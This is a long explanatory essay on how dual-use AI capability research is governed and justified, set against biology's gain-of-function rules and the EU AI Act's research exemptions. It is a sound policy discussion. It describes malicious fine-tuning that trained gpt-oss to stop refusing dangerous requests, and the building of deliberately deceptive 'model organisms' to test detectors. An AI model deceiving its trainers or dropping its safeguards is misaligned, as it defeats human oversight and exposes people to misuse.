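# How dual-use research on AI capabilities is governed and justified as safety work

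## What dual-use capability research is and why it is called safety work

Dual-use research produces results that can be used both to protect people and to harm them. A typical proposal in AI is to train a chatbot to be more persuasive in order to measure how dangerous machine persuasion could become. Volunteers would discuss politics with the chatbot, and the team would record how much their opinions change. The results would help a government see what a propagandist could do with such tools, but they would also help the propagandist choose among them.

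*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which tens of thousands of UK adults talked with 19 language models about political issues. The team came from four universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. They used some models as released and trained others on earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. The team argued that nobody knew how persuasive such models could become, or whether cheap training could enable a small model that runs on a laptop to produce effective propaganda. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the choice of prompt by as much as 27%. The team estimated that a conversation combining the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9.4 points in the average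 condition. About 30% of the checkable claims in those most persuasive conversations were inaccurate.

The term "dual-use" has two senses. In export control it means goods and software with both civilian and military uses. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief, contrasts this with the broader sense in US rules on pathogen research, which cover work that might affect public health, crops or the environment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also uses the term broadly, for research and technology with beneficial applications that people could misuse to cause harm. The World Health Organization's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* extends the idea beyond biology to engineering and information technology. The broad sense suits a persuasive chatbot better than the military one, but it covers nearly everything. Even persuasion has protective uses, and *A Research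 Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) treats it as a possible remedy for false beliefs. Calling a study dual-use is therefore little help in deciding whether anyone should run it.

Capability research measures, draws out or increases what an AI model can do. Much of it concerns harmless skills such as translation. The contested part concerns abilities such as persuasion, hacking and help with biological weapons. Its basic tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. The people who do this work consider it safety work because of a safety justification, the argument that a risky study is worth doing because its results help prevent harm.

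### Four degrees of intervention

Capability studies differ in how much the researchers do to the model and to the world outside the laboratory.

- Measuring what a model does: Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models from four companies.
- Eliciting its best performance: Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies in the prompt and found that an instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best.
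- Training it to do more: Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.
- Releasing the result: Hackenburg and colleagues put their code and replication materials in a public repository.

Elicitation and training overlap. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists generating several answers and keeping the best as one elicitation technique. Hackenburg and colleagues use the same technique in one of the methods they call persuasion training. A second model scores at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant sees the highest-scoring one. Malicious fine-tuning, which means further training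 a model to be as harmful as possible in order to measure the worst case, can also both elicit abilities and add to them. Wallace and colleagues uncovered abilities gpt-oss already had by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and added to those abilities by training it on biology problems with a web browser.

Risk tends to rise along this scale because each step leaves more for others to use. A measurement describes an ability that anyone with access to the model already has. Elicitation produces a method that others can follow. Training produces a new set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which somebody could steal or leak. Release gives the method or the weights to strangers, and the researchers cannot take them back. At each step, a reviewer needs to estimate the added risk, which is the risk a study creates beyond what people could already do without it.

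Added risk does not always follow the scale. In the persuasion experiments, the prompt that asked for facts gained 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive, while the method of scoring candidate replies gained only 0.63 points on commercial models. The prompt was therefore the more useful finding for someone who uses a commercial chatbot, and anyone can copy it. The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was further up the scale but revealed less, because OpenAI kept the dangerous weights private and published only an outline of the method. Even releasing a model can add little risk if equivalents are already available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites this as one reason for releasing the ordinary version of gpt-oss, since another freely downloadable model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests.

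Risk to participants follows a different pattern, because even a study that only measures persuasion persuades the people who take part. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, a commercial model the researchers had not modified, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained.

### The four usual justifications

Researchers defend such work on four grounds: it shows how large a risk is, lets them test defences, gives policymakers evidence, and lets defenders learn something before an adversary does. Each of these arguments holds only under certain conditions.

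To measure a risk, testers must elicit nearly as much capability from the model as a real attacker could. AISI reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a test without it may make a model look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. How close any such effort comes to the true maximum remains "a messy empirical question", according to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. Test scores must also reflect harm outside the laboratory. For biological weapons, testers want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it, but Wallace and colleagues estimated it from benchmark questions rather than by observing novices at work. Hackenburg and colleagues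 acknowledge a similar gap, since few people may sit through long political arguments with a chatbot unless they are paid to. Finally, a decision should depend on the results. The gpt-oss results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The case for testing defences is clearest in Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues' *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). These Anthropic researchers propose building models with a known failing, such as deceiving their trainers, much as biologists breed animals with a known disease. A model that deceives well will escape detection, so to test whether their methods catch deception, researchers need a model they know is deceptive. The test is useful only if the manufactured failing resembles the natural one or is harder to stop. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model which pursues a bad goal because of a prompt may work differently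 from one that acquired the goal in training, and they suggest producing the same failing in several ways. Even then, success against a manufactured failing is limited evidence of safety. A commenter on *Three types of model organism*, a 2026 forum post, observed that such models can show that a failure exists but can never prove that one does not.

Evidence for policymakers must change what they believe or do, and they must interpret it correctly. Hubinger and colleagues hoped for the kind of scientific consensus that led governments to protect the ozone layer. They also described a scale of realism for demonstrations, ranging from training a model to misbehave to prove that it can, to finding misbehaviour that appears even though the developers trained against it. Demonstrations in which researchers train the model to misbehave are the easiest to produce and the weakest evidence that the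 failure is likely. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes such experiments as "stress tests, not ordinary interactions", a caveat without which legislators would misunderstand the result.

Studying a dangerous capability before an adversary does is worth a risk if the adversary would discover it anyway, if defenders can use the time gained, and if publication does not itself erase the lead. In the persuasion study, a model small enough for a laptop became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one after training that actors of modest means could copy, which offers some support for the first condition. But the AI Security Institute sees little evidence so far that anyone uses such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, so it is hard to say how long the lead would be. Such research also becomes less valuable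 as a warning as its findings become widely known. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. Showing that this is possible no longer alerts anyone, so a new study has to offer something that defenders lack, such as a way to detect or blunt the technique.

The four grounds are so broad that a researcher can cite at least one of them for almost any advance in capability. Critics call it safetywashing when researchers abuse this freedom to present ordinary capability progress as safety progress. The forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends early work on training models from human ratings, but it also warns its own side against "a vague association" between progress in that technique and progress in making AI safe.

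### The gain-of-function comparison

Biologists have argued over a similar defence for years. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The "dangerous" kind makes the organism more harmful, often to prepare for a natural outbreak. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) denies federal money to the dangerous kind, but it does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern" takes part.

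Around 2022, the forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asked whether AI research deserved the same suspicion as gain-of-function research in biology. It separated capabilities, which people want AI systems to have, from gained functions that "no sane person wants", such as a system's knowing whether it is under test or in real use. It argued that researchers cannot check whether their detectors and remedies work without building the dangerous parts, but that building them requires precautions, though it was unclear which ones. Commenters disputed the definition more than this dilemma. One pointed out that biologists do not worry about a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin, and that the AI counterpart would be training a general-purpose model to find unknown software flaws. Another thought that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter, so only the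 danger of the particular function counts.

A second post, *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, argued that the danger of misuse is greater in AI than in biology, because anyone could reuse a published component. It considered an accidental leak less of a danger, because somebody would have to install the component on purpose. The point about leaks is persuasive for an inert piece of a network but much less so for a model that can run commands and use the internet. Hubinger and colleagues argued instead that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm even if researchers made them deceptive. That argument stops holding as models improve, which is why they urged researchers to do the work early.

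In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic objected that people who build AI failures in the laboratory use the same arguments as virologists who strengthen viruses. A respondent said that letting a weak model outwit a weak overseer creates negligible risk from a leak, but that fine-tuning a model to see how close it is to a dangerous ability carries real risk. As with virus research, the respondent argued, the benefits of such fine-tuning have to be weighed against its risks, and never checking is also risky if the danger turns out to be real. The respondent admitted that researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the least worried people choose to do it, and called for outside oversight.

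Another forum writer argued that the disagreement is about what would happen without the research. A new pathogen will probably never appear unless a laboratory makes it, whereas AI companies are building more capable models anyway. This supports studying failings that ordinary development is likely to produce, but not creating a danger that nobody else was about to create. Weighing risks and benefits also requires a method, and AI researchers cannot take a settled one from biology. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that no international standard exists for risk-benefit analysis of dual-use research.

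### Who decides, and in what order

Lawmakers, companies, review boards and publishers all do this weighing, and their decisions usually affect a study in that order. Lawmakers come first because their rules are in place before anyone writes a proposal. They may forbid a kind of work, attach duties to it, or write a research exemption, a clause that excludes research or testing from a law. Companies come next because they own most of the strongest models and decide who may probe or retrain them. Many also publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they track and what they do when a model reaches them. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, depended on OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train their scoring model.

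Before recruiting participants, a team goes to a review board, typically an institutional review board (IRB), which approves research on human participants. The persuasion study had approval from MIT's committee on human subjects, a departmental ethics committee at Oxford and a research assurance board at AISI. The work reaches journals and conferences last.

Not every study goes through all four. A study without human participants may never reach an IRB. A company that tests its own model can make the whole decision internally, as OpenAI did when its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss tests. In biology, guidelines from the European Virus Archive (2024) advise researchers to weigh dual-use risk from the grant application onwards, but note that in practice the question often comes up only at publication. By then the experiment is over, and a publisher can affect only how far the results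 spread.

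## How biology reviews dangerous research, and how far its model fits AI

Biologists have no standard method for weighing dual-use risk, but they have decades of experience trying to control it. The United States has rewritten its rules repeatedly since 2004, usually after an alarming experiment, an accident or a change of government. Its latest policy, from July 2026, denies federal money to some kinds of research that earlier rules only required to be reviewed.

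### From review to prohibition

The American system grew out of self-regulation. In 1974 biologists voluntarily paused experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that they then met at Asilomar in California and wrote their own safety principles. They were concerned about accidents, but attention shifted to misuse after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001.

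In 2004 a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It named seven "experiments of concern": making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen resistant to drugs, making it more virulent, making it more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it escape detection, and turning an agent or toxin into a weapon. The committee wanted such experiments reviewed by other scientists, not banned. That year the US government also created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises it on the risks of such research.

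The board's hardest case came in 2011. H5N1 bird flu rarely infected people (about 600 known cases from 1997 to early 2013), but its estimated death rate exceeded 50%. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily among mammals. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested this in ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the flu strain behind the 2009 pandemic, while Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam passed a modified H5N1 strain from ferret to ferret and let it evolve. Both viruses became able to spread through the air between cages, Fouchier's after as few as five mutations.

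NIH officials had apparently judged the studies well designed when they funded them. The public dispute about misuse began only when the manuscripts were ready. The advisory board first recommended unanimously that the journals report the finding but leave out the exact mutations. It later reversed itself, and *Nature* and *Science* published revised papers in 2012. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, dissented because he thought publication too risky. Meanwhile, H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped their work until January 2013, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. A review at the manuscript stage could still have kept the mutations secret, but researchers had already made the viruses.

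The government responded with rules that applied earlier in a project. Its March 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern" required federal agencies to look for projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce any of seven listed effects. A second policy, in the Federal Register (2014), gave universities and other institutions similar duties. That year, after unrelated safety lapses in laboratories, the government paused new funding for gain-of-function work on certain pathogens with pandemic potential. It ended the pause in 2017 and began reviewing such projects case by case, with eight criteria for funding.

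In May 2024 the White House merged the two tracks into one policy. More studies would need special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules were narrower than those proposed the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter controls since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

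That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service [CRS], 2025) noted that institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules. Two months later, a longer CRS report (2025) still found it unclear whether the older policies applied in place of those rules. The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

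### The July 2026 policy, step by step

The US Government policy works as a sequence of filters, most of them before any money changes hands.

1. Before applying for federal funds, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) decides whether the project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and confirms the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application.
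2. If the answer may be yes, the investigator and the institution's review entity write an initial risk-benefit analysis. The entity has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
3. If a federal agency is considering the proposal for funding, the investigator and the review entity prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan sets out changes to the experiment that keep it clear of the prohibited category, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity and restricted access to materials.
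4. A single independent review body for the whole government examines the file and makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days where practicable. In a public health emergency or a matter critical to national security, it can do so within 30.
5. Once the project has funding, the institution's review entity checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.
6. If the work at any point may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator stops immediately and notifies the institution and the funder within 24 hours.
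7. The independent body may audit up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, the statements in which investigators declared that their projects raised no such concern.

Violators can immediately lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own. Grant agreements must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This language refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deception.

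Summaries differ on whether the policy prohibits seven outcomes or eight. The text lists seven. Research with a biological agent comes under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of them, and could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

- enhancing the agent's harmful effects;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
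- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. The list has eight outcomes if mirror organisms are counted separately.

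The seven outcomes closely match the effects that triggered a review under the 2012 policy. But an investigator whose project would produce one of them can no longer get federal funding by arguing that the benefits are large enough, and the rules now cover all biological agents instead of a fixed list. The government calls this a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach.

The independent body therefore decides only whether a project that looks as if it might be dangerous falls outside the ban. Although its paperwork covers risks and benefits, it does not decide whether a dangerous experiment is worth doing. However, a footnote tells reviewers to weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, without explaining whether a large enough contribution would take the study out of the prohibited category. The thresholds for the two categories are also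 close. Research is prohibited if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and open to review if experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood".

The review body is independent of any one funder but not of the government, because federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It is still a real change from the earlier system, in which the agency that wanted to fund a study also judged its risks.

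The first deadlines have passed. Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to create the review body, and it is unclear whether it exists yet. They had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still advised institutions to watch for the agencies' guidance.

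The delay holds back research, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects suspended until both the guidance and the review mechanisms are in place. There are 40 such projects from 2025, according to a *Science* article translated in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others study the antibodies people make against pathogens and don't use the pathogens directly.

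### Why software is mostly outside the rules

The ban applies to research "with a biological agent", which the policy defines as a microorganism, a toxin, infectious material or a component of one. This definition doesn't cover computer models, so the policy allows a scientist to design a new pathogen with software unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism or to modify an existing one to match the design.

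This means the control applies at the laboratory stage. That is reasonable if building a pathogen is much harder than designing it, and if the person who builds it is a scientist applying for a federal grant. It offers no protection against someone who works privately from a published design. The policy does cover dangerous information to some extent. Its definition of negative consequences includes an "information hazard", and investigators must consider "informational" risks when they assess their own projects. But that duty does not extend the ban to a design that stays on a computer.

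People had noticed this gap before the 2024 policy appeared. In 2022 the biosecurity advisory board was discussing programs that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). After the policy appeared, an opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called for rules on AI tools that make it easier to create toxins and designer microbes.

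Under the 2026 policy, the White House science office is to bring agencies together in a group that monitors developments where biology and AI meet, including purely computational research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as a new oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology. However, the policy gives the group no power to approve or stop anything, and it does not specify the group's members or a date for its first report. The group's findings could influence the policy's next revision, since the science office must review the policy at least every four years and take new technology into account.

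Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also screen orders, which adds a check between the design and the organism. Most people who want to build a virus from a digital sequence have to order DNA this way. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening mandatory. In November NIH told the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, starting in July 2027. Screening works regardless of which AI model produced the design. There is no equivalent check for persuasion or hacking, because the model's output is already the finished tool.

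### Too strict or too weak

Microbiologists object mainly to the breadth of the new rules. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was unclear and warned that the ban would weaken preparation for outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research into detecting and treating disease. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they often cannot predict the results.

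Some of these complaints predate the policy. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist, told Undark in 2024 that colleagues who study coronaviruses or flu had stopped work for up to six months while reviewers assessed the risk, a long time for a doctoral student. Ralph Baric, whose laboratory showed that bat coronaviruses could threaten people, feared that strict rules would push the work to countries with looser ones.

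Critics on the other side consider the earlier oversight too weak. Relman and Megan Palmer were among the scientists who called for a reset of US and global policy in CISAC's *Strengthen Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*. The opinion article on the 2024 policy objected that it covered only government-funded research. Containment has also failed repeatedly. A report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* counted more than 2,300 laboratory-acquired infections between 1979 and 2015. The New Atlantis makes a more basic criticism, that experts treated a political question as a technical one and kept it among themselves, so they had little public trust when politicians intervened.

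Lipsitch does not belong entirely to either camp. He has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, but he told Reardon that agencies could implement the new policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". That description is fair, because the policy prohibits a broad class of work and the guidance that will define its limits has not yet appeared.

The argument about rules reflects a disagreement about whether the H5N1 studies did any good. Lipsitch argues that mutations found in a laboratory may not be the ones that arise in nature, and that the studies added nothing new for developing countermeasures. Troy Sutton, a flu researcher, replies that the particular mutations matter less than their effects. The two teams found different mutations, but all the relevant ones were in the same surface protein. Researchers now check that protein in new H5N1 strains and prioritize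 strains with such changes for vaccine development. Baric accepts that the work had scientific value but says it also left a published template for making flu spread between ferrets.

More than ten years after publication, specialists still disagree about the benefit of the most famous gain-of-function experiments. A reviewer who must judge such a benefit in advance can only forecast it. Sutton's defence is nonetheless the right kind, because it identifies a decision that the results changed. Researchers proposing a dangerous AI study can do the same by specifying which safeguard, release decision or rule their findings would affect.

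### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The threat of losing federal grants does little to deter a company that does not need them. OpenAI ran its malicious fine-tuning on its own model, gpt-oss, and no federal funder could require a written attestation first. Biology has the same gap on a smaller scale. Federal policy has generally not covered privately funded pathogen research, apart from rules on possessing and transferring certain dangerous agents. The 2026 policy itself states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work would take new legislation.

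Biology's review system partly covers privately funded research by attaching conditions to federal money. A university that receives any federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research and report the privately funded cases every year. A similar condition on AI funding would cover most American universities. It could also cover companies if the government attached it to contracts instead of grants, but only companies that valued the contracts more than their freedom to run the studies.

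Containment also works differently for AI. A laboratory can keep a virus behind locked doors and filtered air, and someone who wants to recreate it needs skill, equipment and materials. A thief can copy model weights without removing the original, and each copy works as well as the first. The H5N1 dispute is a closer parallel, because by then the advisory board was trying to contain information, but it still doesn't match some AI findings. The board could propose leaving out a few mutations while letting the journals report that airborne spread was possible. In the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, so reporting the finding also disclosed the method.

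AI has one advantage over biology, though, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw access after a problem emerges, while nobody can recall a spreading virus. That advantage disappears once the model's weights are public.

Biological review also assumes an experiment has a fairly specific aim. Reviewers can ask whether a particular set of mutations is likely to make a particular virus more transmissible. A general-purpose language model improves at many things at once, and the same training in programming can help it both repair and attack software. If reviewers applied the "non-trivial likelihood" test to each new frontier model, experts would probably expect some dangerous ability to grow almost every time. The rule would then cover ordinary product development as well as the safety studies it was supposed to sort.

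Applying the ban literally to AI would stop some of the most useful safety work. Malicious fine-tuning aims at the equivalent of the first prohibited outcome, and building a deceptive model to test detectors aims at the equivalent of the third, which includes evading detection. A company training a stronger model for sale would not be aiming at any prohibited outcome, so it could go ahead if it judged the risk less than substantial. Yet its model might reach millions of people, while the research models would stay in the laboratory. The outcomes are therefore more useful for deciding which AI studies need a closer look than for deciding which ones to forbid.

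Until 2026 biologists could also start with a list of 15 agents, and an investigator who worked with none of them usually didn't have to check any further. AI researchers have no agreed list of dangerous models, and any list of names would soon be out of date. They can list abilities instead, such as helping a novice produce a pathogen, but then someone has to test a model for the ability before knowing whether the rules apply. Having no list may also leave researchers unsure what the rules cover. Microbiologists complained of this within days after the US government dropped its list in order to catch unforeseen dangers.

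The biology model is hardest to apply to AI harms that build up gradually. As an example of significant consequences, the US policy gives the uncontrolled spread of an agent that puts so many people in hospital that the health system cannot function properly. Experts may disagree about how likely such an event is, but they would recognise it. Persuasion has no comparable event. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far a conversation moved people's opinions, but no particular shift marks the point at which persuasion becomes dangerous. The danger depends on how many people talk to the system, whether its claims are true, who controls it and whether opponents have one as well. The same technique may also persuade people to accept a vaccine, whereas a more transmissible bird flu has hardly any good use outside research.

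Several parts of the biological procedure would still work for AI despite these differences, though each needs an authority that can require it. A written attestation makes one identifiable person responsible for saying that a study is safe. Audits of negative attestations check the judgement of researchers who never asked for a review, which matters in a field where they classify their own work. The duty to stop and report suits AI particularly well, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and a team can halt a computation more easily than it can account for every sample of a virus.

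### Proposals to adapt biology's criteria

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2024), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, propose extending the framework for dual use research of concern to language models. They argue that its criteria could be redefined for this purpose, and they value the framework partly for its political role in making society more aware of what generative AI may do. They start from the older biological system, in which research went to review if it matched a listed concern.

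This proposal fits AI better than the 2026 prohibition does. Categories that only trigger a review can be somewhat vague without stopping valuable work, and they can describe abilities instead of naming agents, as biology did. The proposal is weaker for privately funded research. New criteria would help a university committee or a public funder that already has the power to refuse a project, but a company could adopt, reinterpret or ignore them. A review also leaves the problem of thresholds unsolved, because the committee still needs some basis for deciding how much persuasion is too much.

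In *Assessing Dual Use Risks in AI Research*, Brenneis (2025) mainly argues that safeguards have to begin early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. Brenneis compares the obstacles to governing AI with those in the life sciences. The H5N1 case supports early safeguards, and the ease of copying software supports them strongly, since a reviewer who sees a project before training can still prevent the weights from existing. However, early reviewers have to make predictions when researchers know least about a general-purpose model. A single decision at the proposal stage would miss abilities that appear later, so reviewers would also need something like biology's annual checks and its duty to halt.

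In *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues draw on biologists' experience with dual-use research to decide which abilities of AI models deserve the most attention. They argue that evaluations should prioritize pandemic-scale harms and take place before a model is deployed, while there is still time to add safeguards.

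This proposal is the best suited to the lack of a list, because it replaces dangerous agents with a small number of dangerous capabilities. Its threshold is also usable, but only because it concentrates on catastrophic biological harm, so it would not help someone reviewing a persuasion study. Its criteria identify the capabilities that developers should test for before they release a model, whereas biological review boards have to decide whether research is safe enough to run. A committee would still have to make that decision about the tests, because testing for dangerous capabilities is itself capability research and may require someone to elicit or even strengthen them.

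## What the law requires of such research and what it exempts

Federally funded biologists in the United States must follow a policy written specifically for dangerous experiments. AI researchers have no equivalent, so their lawyers must work out how broader laws on AI products, computer crime and copyright apply to a study.

The EU's AI Act requires some capability research on the largest models. Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation among the risks these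 companies must address, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. Some tests that universities run voluntarily may therefore be legally required of these companies.

### Does the AI Act apply to the study at all?

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two research exemptions. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) call them the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*.

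The scientific-use exemption, Article 2(6), excludes finished AI systems and models, along with their output, from the Act if scientific research and development is the only reason anyone built them and brought them into use. The development-phase exemption, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, even if the developer intends to sell the result. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that this includes "product-oriented research".

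The scientific-use exemption depends on why a tool was built as well as on how researchers use it. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a company's system for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research. The exemption does not apply, because the company did not develop the system solely for science. By the same reasoning, the exemption covers a model that a university trains only to study persuasion, but not a commercial chatbot used in the same experiment. The experiment is not illegal for that reason, but the chatbot's developer keeps its usual duties, and the university becomes a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

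The law is less clear about tools that start as products and end up as research instruments. Meszaros and colleagues think the wording rules out the exemption for such tools, but that this result would make no sense. Malicious fine-tuning raises the same difficulty, because it turns a model built for general use into one that only researchers will run. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models help a little. Under them, someone who modifies another company's model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training, a threshold few academic projects come near.

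Publication can bring a project back under the Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that lawmakers did not account for how often researchers publish code and models with their papers, and that even an online demonstration can count as an AI system. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules.

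The development-phase exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Such testing requires participants' consent and, for high-risk systems, approval from an authority. But the Act does not define "real-world conditions". Meszaros and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that runs in a hospital room and sends data to the developer without showing doctors anything. They conclude that this may still be real-world testing, because the system is being used for its intended purpose.

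Persuasion studies raise the equivalent problem of deciding what counts as a laboratory. Paid volunteers who agree to talk to a chatbot on a survey website are in something close to a simulated environment, even at home. A researcher who put the same chatbot on a public forum would have trouble relying on the exemption, because the people arguing with it there are not in such an environment.

Michèle Finck, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, writes of a "lost research exemption" because the provisions are too ambiguous to give researchers the safe space that lawmakers intended. Finck worries mainly about researchers who cannot tell whether they are complying. Meszaros and colleagues also worry that companies could label commercial work as research, which is easier because EU law has no common definition of scientific research. Clearer guidance would help with both problems, but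 a broad definition of research would reassure researchers while also giving companies more room to mislabel commercial work.

### What if the model never leaves the company?

AI companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The EU AI Act never explicitly mentions such use, and *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act covers it.

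Several provisions of the EU AI Act suggest that it covers AI systems used only inside a company. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Dublin arguably does this. The Act also applies to people in the EU who use an AI system under their own authority, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. An American company could therefore come under the Act by sending its European staff research results that an internal system produced in California.

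The main counterargument relies on the difference between a system and a model. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Under another recital, a provider's duties do not apply to its own model if the provider uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

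Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a bare model and instead build it into a system with tools and permissions. Once that system is in service, under the same recital, the model inside it counts as being on the market. Pistillo reads the provisions together to mean that the Act covers internal use, but not the research and testing that come before it or systems built and used solely for science. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, stresses that the scientific-use exemption is selective and does not cover internal use as a whole.

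This reading is plausible for a coding agent that hundreds of employees use every day, but less so for a model that never reaches anyone in the EU. Even if Pistillo is right, most capability studies would remain outside the Act, because a model that only an evaluation team handles is still being tested. That changes if the company also uses the model in its own work, for example to write code for its successor. A company that wants to rely on an exemption therefore has a reason to keep its dangerous research models away from ordinary staff.

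### What if a test escapes the laboratory?

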